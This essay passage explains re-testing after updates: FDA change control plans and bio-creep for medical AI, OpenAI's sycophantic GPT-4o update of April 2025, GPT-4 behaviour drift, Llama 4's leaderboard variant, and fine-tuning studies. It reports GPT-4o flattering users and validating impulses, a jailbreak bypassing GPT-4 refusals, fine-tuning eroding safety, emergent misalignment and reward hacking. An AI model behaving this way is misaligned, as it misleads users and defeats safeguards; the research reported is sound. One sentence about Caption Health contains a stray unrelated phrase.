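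The guidance also warns that tests may find no errors because they were superficial. But it is not binding, and manufacturers judge for themselves how much regression testing is appropriate. A manufacturer that underestimates how much a change affects will probably also choose too few tests. The FDA has since replaced only the guidance's section on software for production and quality systems, so the advice on changes to devices still applies. Makers of medical AI can also use newer plans to have some updates approved in advance.

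## Medical AI: updates approved in advance

ContaCT is a program that searches CT scans of the brain for blocked large arteries and alerts a specialist when it suspects one. In the study behind its authorisation by the FDA in 2018, it flagged 87% of the scans that showed a blockage (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 89% of those that did not (its *specificity*). *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses ContaCT as an example of a device that its manufacturer might want to keep improving, by training it on more scans or adding information from patients' health records. But the 87% and 89% describe the version that the FDA reviewed, and a retrained model is a new configuration that may do better or worse.

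The FDA traditionally avoided this problem by authorising only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. With a locked model, however, patients do not benefit from what the manufacturer learns from new data.

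### When a software change needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer files a notification of substantial equivalence, as AECL did for the Therac-25. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. New kinds of lower-risk device can go through De Novo review.

After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must file again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters the intended use. The manufacturer decides this itself and records its reasons if it does not file. Under FDA guidance on software changes, a patch that only strengthens security or a repair that only restores the device to its cleared specification usually needs no new filing. A change does need one if it adds a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards do not control, or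 if it could significantly affect how well the device performs its medical task.

The rule applies to changes that improve a model's performance as well as those that worsen it. A company that retrains its model to find many more blocked arteries will generally have to return to the FDA for another review, so the rule can discourage the updates that would help patients most.

### What a change control plan contains

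A manufacturer can submit future changes to the FDA together with the device, in a *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release the updates it covers without a new submission for each. The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, and Congress gave it explicit authority to accept such plans in 2022. The final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), came out that December, and the agency revised it in August 2025.

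A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

For a hypothetical stroke program, the company might state in the description that it will retrain the model on images from two more makes of scanner. The protocol might require the company to test the new version on 500 scans with a blockage, none used in training, and to keep the old version in use if the new one loses more than two percentage points of sensitivity. The impact assessment might include the risk that the retrained model could do worse on the original scanners, and the protocol would then include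 a separate test for those.

A plan therefore still requires re-testing. The FDA approves the test method and pass mark in advance, and the manufacturer runs the test and acts on the result without waiting for FDA review.

The plan can also be part of what defines a type of device. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) sets out an FDA order that began with a program from Caption Health for estimating the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The order identifies two risks from the plan, that an agreed modification may make the output inaccurate and that users may misunderstand what has changed. Manufacturers must therefore describe the modifications and the device's current performance in the labelling, and include a version history, which schools that chose keepin'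 it REAL from a national registry did not have. Manufacturers must also test on data independent of the training data, with enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each.

Some changes fall outside any plan. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not give blanket permission for a device to learn by itself, for new intended uses or for unrestricted replacement of the model. The stroke company, for example, could not use its plan to start detecting tumours. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a comparable exemption in that law for changes defined in advance.

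### Plans in use and a published update

Few manufacturers have used this option so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents mentioned a list of modifications for 90% of the plans and an impact assessment for 72%.

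Change control plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with a plan, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or stated how far performance could fall before the manufacturer had to retrain the model. The full plans may contain such rules, but doctors who buy the devices cannot check.

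Published results of updates made under a plan are even rarer. One comes from the developers of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 when some of this information is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

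Version 2 had a sensitivity of 44.6%, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and a specificity of 88.0%, compared with 86.6%. Version 2 found 37 patients and version 1 found 34, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points. The data therefore do not show that version 2 is more sensitive, but they make a large loss of sensitivity unlikely.

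The plan allowed a loss of up to ten points. That is generous for a program with a sensitivity of 41%, because ten points is about a quarter of the patients version 1 found. The developers derived this margin from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, so a smaller original study, with a wider interval, would have allowed an even larger loss. As a second safeguard, version 2 also had to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity.

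Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the baseline for the comparison both as the originally authorised version and as the prior version. These are the same for a first update but would differ for version 3, where the choice between them could matter a great deal.

### How small permitted losses add up

The ten points in the Fibresolve plan are a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of performance allowed in a new version when it is tested against an older one. Some margin is necessary because no test of limited size can prove that two versions are equally good. A slightly less sensitive version may also be worthwhile if it raises fewer false alarms or works on cheaper equipment.

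Performance can decline when each accepted version becomes the standard for the next. Researchers who test drugs call this decline *bio-creep*. For example, if a program starts with a true sensitivity of 90%, the margin allows a loss of two points, and every update loses 1.5 points, then each update stays within the margin but sensitivity falls to 84% after four updates.

| Version | True sensitivity | Loss against previous version | Loss against original |
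|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 88.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Update 2 | 87.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Update 3 | 85.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Update 10 | 75.0% | 1.5 points | 15.0 points |

If the manufacturer compares each update only with its predecessor, all ten stay within the margin, but the number of patients the program misses rises from 100 to 250 of every 1,000 with the disease. If the manufacturer compared each update with the original, it would reject the second, because sensitivity would already have fallen by three percentage points.

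This example assumes that the manufacturer can measure sensitivity exactly. In practice it has to estimate it from a limited number of patients. With 500 positive cases for each version, the standard error of the difference between 90% and 88.5% is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500 + 0.885 × 0.115 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0196

or about 1.96 percentage points. The true loss of 1.5 points is then only about 0.8 standard errors. A conventional significance test would detect it about 12% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take roughly 6,700 positive cases per version. A manufacturer that releases an update whenever the test finds no significant loss will therefore release most updates of this kind.

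Running both versions on the same patients helps, because differences between patients cancel out. If the two versions disagree on 5% of the 500 positive cases, the same loss is about 1.5 standard errors, which is still too small to detect reliably.

In a proper non-inferiority test, the new version passes only if the confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the margin. With separate samples of 500 positive cases, a two-point margin and a one-sided 5% test, an update that loses 1.5 points would pass only about 8% of the time. But an update exactly as good as the old version would also fail about 72% of the time. A manufacturer with few cases therefore has a reason to ask for a wide margin, which allows more bio-creep.

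### Approval policies in simulation

Feng and colleagues compared rules for deciding which updates to release. Their definition of an acceptable update covers several measures of performance at once. Let m₁(f) be the sensitivity of version f and m₂(f) its specificity, and let ε be the margin. A new version g is acceptable compared with f if

mₖ(g) ≥ mₖ(f) − ε for both measures, and mₖ(g) > mₖ(f) for at least one

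So a new version may lose a little sensitivity if it gains specificity, or the reverse. Over successive updates, a manufacturer can still end up with a version that is worse on both. In one of the simulations, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. After two such updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower.

The researchers set the margin at five points and ran every simulation 50 times. They gave the policies these names:

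- *Fixed* keeps the original version.
- *Blind* releases every update.
- *Reset* tests each update against the last approved version.
- *Baseline* tests each update against the original.
- *BAC*, short for bad approval count, tests each update against all the versions approved so far.
- *BABR*, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, does the same but becomes more permissive after clear improvements.

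BAC also limits how often chance leads to a bad approval, meaning the approval of an update that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. A policy that tests 20 worthless updates at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of approving at least one if the tests are independent. BAC instead keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. Without a window, the allowance would run down until the policy could approve hardly anything.

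The table gives sensitivity under each policy in three of the simulations. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Policy | Updates get steadily worse: final version | Updates improve, then alternate between decline and improvement: final version | Same model retrained on growing data: average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Becomes useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
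| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Bio-creep appeared under Reset when the updates got steadily worse. The policy rejected most of the roughly 200 proposals, but the nine or so it approved together lowered sensitivity by seven points. Baseline prevented this, as the worked example suggests.

But Baseline failed when the updates improved at first, because it compared each update only with the original. Once a program has risen well above its original 70%, a later version can lose most of that gain and still beat the original. BAC and BABR did well in both situations because they also required each update to perform about as well as the best version approved so far.

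These results depend on stable conditions. In another simulation, the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, so a version that was worse on average could look better when the manufacturer tested it. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the original version. This limitation matters in practice because hospitals' scanners, patients and treatments change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that still limit errors when the data shift.

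### The cost of waiting for a better version

Critics of heavy re-testing argue that it keeps worse versions in use for longer, and the last column of the table supports them. When the developer only retrained the same model on more and more data, releasing every update untested gave an average sensitivity of 92.2%, almost ten points higher than under BAC. Every policy that allowed updates had reached about 95% by the end, but patients diagnosed before then would have had a less accurate test under BAC.

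That result is not enough reason for a regulator to adopt Blind, because nobody knows beforehand whether a manufacturer's updates will be improvements. The same policy made the program useless when the updates got steadily worse. The table also shows that never updating lost far more sensitivity than careful testing did, averaging 57.4%.

Feng and colleagues add that slower policies can catch up. A test may miss several small improvements, but as they accumulate, the developer will eventually propose a version that is clearly better. Large improvements can be detected with few cases. About 200 positive cases per version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90%. Delay still lowers average performance when large improvements come quickly. In a simulation in which each proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, average sensitivity was 79.0% under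 Blind and 75.3% under BAC.

Re-testing an update is also harder when doctors take longer to learn the right answer. A neuroradiologist can check a brain scan soon after the program has read it. Feng and colleagues contrast this with a blood test for early cancer, for which researchers wait up to 30 months to see whether a doctor diagnoses the disease. If such a study were repeated for each update, an update could be out of date before its study ended. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

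Harrison.ai, an Australian firm that makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt certain products from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a clearance for the same type of device. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company calling current policies "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) replied that the exemption would go beyond incremental updates and let entirely new products into clinics without review.

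The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that a past clearance does not show that a manufacturer will develop its next device well. For one type of product, every application the agency cleared over several years had first been put on hold, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software.

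Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a device worse. The FDA disagreed, because a doctor looking at a mammogram often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA's objection is strong when losses are small. If 500 confirmed cases are usually too few to detect a loss of 1.5 points, a radiologist who sees a few cases a week is very unlikely to notice it.

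The agency instead recommended change control plans, which answer part of the objection. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements. Developers don't have to wait for the FDA to release an update covered by a plan, but they still have to spend time and money testing it.

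### Recalls and the evidence behind the first clearance

An update that is as good as the original helps patients only if the original worked, and many AI devices reached the market with little evidence that they did. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that clinical performance studies had been reported for half of the devices at the time of approval. Only 2% of those studies were randomised trials. According to the documents, a quarter of the devices had no clinical study.

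*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. These early recalls suggest that some faults were there from the start, although many devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall.

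Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. The four main categories of cause account for 180 recalls, which leaves only two for changes made after the device went on sale. That share is far below the 79% of software recalls in the 1990s that the FDA traced to such changes. But the two studies classified causes differently, and a faulty update can show up as a diagnostic error. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so their count is a poor measure of how often updates go wrong.

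A second study offers less certain evidence of the link with validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, 2.6% of those with one and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. After adjustment for other characteristics, missing information was associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

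Hardware was more clearly associated with recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs. Many recalls of "AI-enabled devices" may therefore have little to do with the model. In addition, the problem that users and manufacturers had reported most often for recalled devices was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected.

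Weak evidence can also pass from one 510(k) device to the next, because the earlier device may have relied on an even earlier one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in the evidence spread along these chains. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* traced the chains for devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third began with a product that had no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the way. Each clearance compares a product with a predecessor, as Reset does, so small differences can add up to a device quite unlike the first. A change control plan cannot prevent this, because it covers only updates to a single device.

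## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI decides for itself which tests an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, must pass, unlike a manufacturer with an FDA-authorised change control plan. In April 2025 OpenAI ran several kinds of test on a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and released it because the scores were good. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw it. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. None of the launch tests measured this fault, which is known as *sycophancy*.

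OpenAI published two accounts of its own mistake, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees in their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### From release to rollback

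OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. It began releasing the April update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

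Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users had talked to at least three configurations under the name GPT-4o: the previous version, the April version, and the April version with new instructions.

### What changed in training

For each update of GPT-4o, OpenAI does a new round of *post-training*, which turns a base model that can only continue a text into one that answers users. The model first learns from examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and OpenAI scores them with several *reward signals*, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

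For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic too.

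An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight of user ratings in the total reward, the two answers score

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Suppose two separate changes each add 0.2 to w. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

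OpenAI describes a similar pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own but the changes together may have contributed to sycophancy. Testing them one at a time could not have revealed this combined effect. But OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch, so the failure was in what those tests covered.

### The checks that the update passed

The table summarises the checks as OpenAI describes them. The safety result comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores.

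| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared data | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Spot checks | Experts' impressions from talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
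| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

The safety evaluations mostly covered requests for help with something harmful, but sycophancy can hurt a user who asks for nothing forbidden, such as someone who wants to know whether to act on an impulse to quit their job.

In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to some users and compared their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI took this as evidence of quality, but the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used as a reward in training. A model trained on users' approval should score well on a test of approval, whether its answers are good advice or flattery. The test also recorded people's immediate reactions, and OpenAI later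 admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI, none of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had more than the testers' vague unease to consider when it decided to launch.

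OpenAI released the update on the strength of good scores, despite the doubts of a few testers, and now calls that decision wrong. The decision was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, because a company that held back every update some tester disliked would release few improvements. OpenAI does not report how often such doubts had turned out to be unfounded.

But OpenAI could have checked the testers' suspicion. Its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. A simple test might have helped, such as presenting the same weak business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, then comparing the responses. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

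OpenAI re-tested the modified model, but not on the property that the modification affected. In a change impact analysis, engineers would have asked what kind of answer earns a thumbs-up, the new reward signal. Agreeing with the user is an obvious candidate, and they would have found that they had no launch test for it.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI described the restored version, which dated from late March, as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had launched the March version without a sycophancy test too, so restoring it did not guarantee safety.

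The two reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was in use for less than a week, so it can hardly account for most of these cases. There was also no comparison group, so the cases are not enough to determine how many crises the chatbot caused or worsened. They are still a reason to ask how sycophantic the other versions were, which OpenAI's launch tests could not have established.

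### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confident false statements) as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to improve its other tests. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. The first post also said that users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

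By the end of November 2025, OpenAI had kept that last promise, and users could pick a personality such as "candid" or "quirky". There are also signs that the models improved. In August, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, worked with a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

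Better behaviour in a later model does not show that OpenAI would now stop a launch over a bad sycophancy score or a tester's objection. Outsiders can rarely check a promise to do so, because they seldom see the versions a company holds back.

OpenAI also still had a commercial reason to trust users' approval over testers' doubts. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

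### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Two years earlier, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) had compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It showed how much a model's answers could change while its name stayed the same. Both models are long out of date, but the argument over the results still matters to anyone interpreting a re-test.

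The first version of the paper became famous for reporting that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model had lost ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program could therefore score 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. When the critics tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime".

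A model's *capability* is what it can do, and its *behaviour* is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can change behaviour drastically with little effect on capability.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include both prime and composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. If the set was evenly split, giving the same answer every time would score 50%. The June result therefore fits the criticism, but the March version did much better. The critics had left out numbers with a factor below 30, which are easy to recognise as not prime, and this may explain why they saw no skill in the March version either.

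Another of the paper's tests separates behaviour from capability more clearly. The researchers asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", which reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits.

| GPT-4 version | Correct when asked plainly | Correct when told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The June version did slightly better when given only the question, but telling it to reason step by step no longer helped much. That looks more like a change in how it responded to the instruction than a loss of mathematical ability.

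The same thing happened with programming, where the share of answers that ran directly as code and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. Software that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have broken, even though the code in those answers had improved.

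The distinction is therefore of little help to someone who relies on an old test, because tests measure behaviour too. AI as Normal Technology makes the same point about products built on these models. Average scores can also hide much of the change. On questions from an American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

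### Llama 4 Maverick

The tested version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the released one from the first day. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the model on 5 April 2025 with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. LMArena bases its ratings on votes from visitors, who enter a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model that people could download.

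The experimental version ranked second. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder adds that leaderboard scores are often very close, so a gap of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality. LMArena also published more than 2,000 comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to give longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, that version dropped only to fifth place, so style seems to explain just part of its success.

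Meta had partly disclosed the difference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the customised version as experimental and that LMArena did not specifically forbid such versions. But Meta did not say that the result applied only to that version and not to the model it was giving away. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human voters, and that LMArena was updating its own policies.

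Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his statement about different models matches Meta's announcement, which attributes the LMArena score to a separate version.

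Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena's leaderboard in the month before the release. LMArena let some companies do this and publish only the scores they chose. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating contains some random error, the highest-scoring one will on average be rated about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of ten points, its score would be about 20 points too high. Several of the researchers have an interest in the matter because they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The researchers want LMArena to publish every score and limit how many variants a company can test at once.

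LMArena could correct the ranking within about a week because Meta had released the model's weights, which let others run and test the exact model users received. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders depend on the company to identify the version. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the leaderboard version is the one customers can use.

### What dated snapshots solve

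Some developers offer *dated snapshots*, versions of a model that stay unchanged and have a date in their names. Customers' software can keep using a snapshot after newer ones appear, and each test result applies to an identifiable version. A company that builds a product on the March snapshot can run its regression tests on the June snapshot before it switches, and stay with March if something breaks. Chen and colleagues could make their comparison only because OpenAI still offered both versions.

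Snapshots only postpone the need for a re-test. In 2023, AI as Normal Technology reported that OpenAI kept them for only a few months and then required developers to move to a newer version. Snapshots also did not help ChatGPT users, whom OpenAI moved to the April 2025 update within two days.

Even if the weights stay the same, other parts of the configuration can change, such as the system prompt or the tools connected to the model. OpenAI has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, so a model with the same weights may behave differently with a new user than with someone who has confided in it for months.

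An old snapshot also keeps its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4 using a popular *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The March version answered 78% of them directly, and the June version 31%. A company that stayed with the March snapshot to keep its test results valid would also have kept the version that was easier to misuse.

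## Fine-tuning language models after they pass safety tests

OpenAI made the GPT-4o update itself and could run any test it wanted before the release. But other people often change a model's weights after its developer has finished testing. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. A bank might train a chatbot on its old customer emails and assume that the chatbot will still refuse to help with fraud because the original model did. This is a bridging argument. Since at least 2023, researchers have been checking such arguments by fine-tuning models and repeating the safety tests.

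### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. They gave these instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers graded 5. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to follow instructions about images. Each fine-tuning run made one pass through its dataset.

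| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. For Llama on Alpaca, the number of instructions whose answers got the worst grade rose from one to 53, far too large a difference to be chance. Training on deliberately harmful examples did much more damage.

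Training with larger steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse, but going through the data more times did not necessarily. In every case, safety declined more in some categories, including malware, fraud and economic harm, than in others. An average over all 11 categories would therefore understate the loss for the bank, which worries mainly about fraud.

Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment still disproves the general assumption that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves safety intact. It also shows that screening customers' training data for harmful content, a safeguard OpenAI already used, cannot prevent a loss of safety caused by harmless data.

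### Narrow training that changed unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. These answers included praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans.

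The researchers call such answers *misaligned*, meaning harmful in ways the developer did not intend. They call the spread of these answers beyond the training task *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The newer GPT-4.1, once fine-tuned, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

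These models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that repeated the test by Qi and colleagues would probably have found little wrong with them. Conversely, models that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. Change impact analysis would be little help in choosing the right test, because it relies on somebody foreseeing what a change could affect, and this result surprised even researchers in the field.

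The effect did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, and it was nearly absent in weaker models. It also seemed to disappear when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues inferred that the assistant's apparent intention matters as well as the code it writes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching examples and again saw almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they presented the questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the rate was 0.3%.

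Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists further cases. Some followed reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, and one of these arose in a developer's real training process. Another came from rewards with no harmful content.

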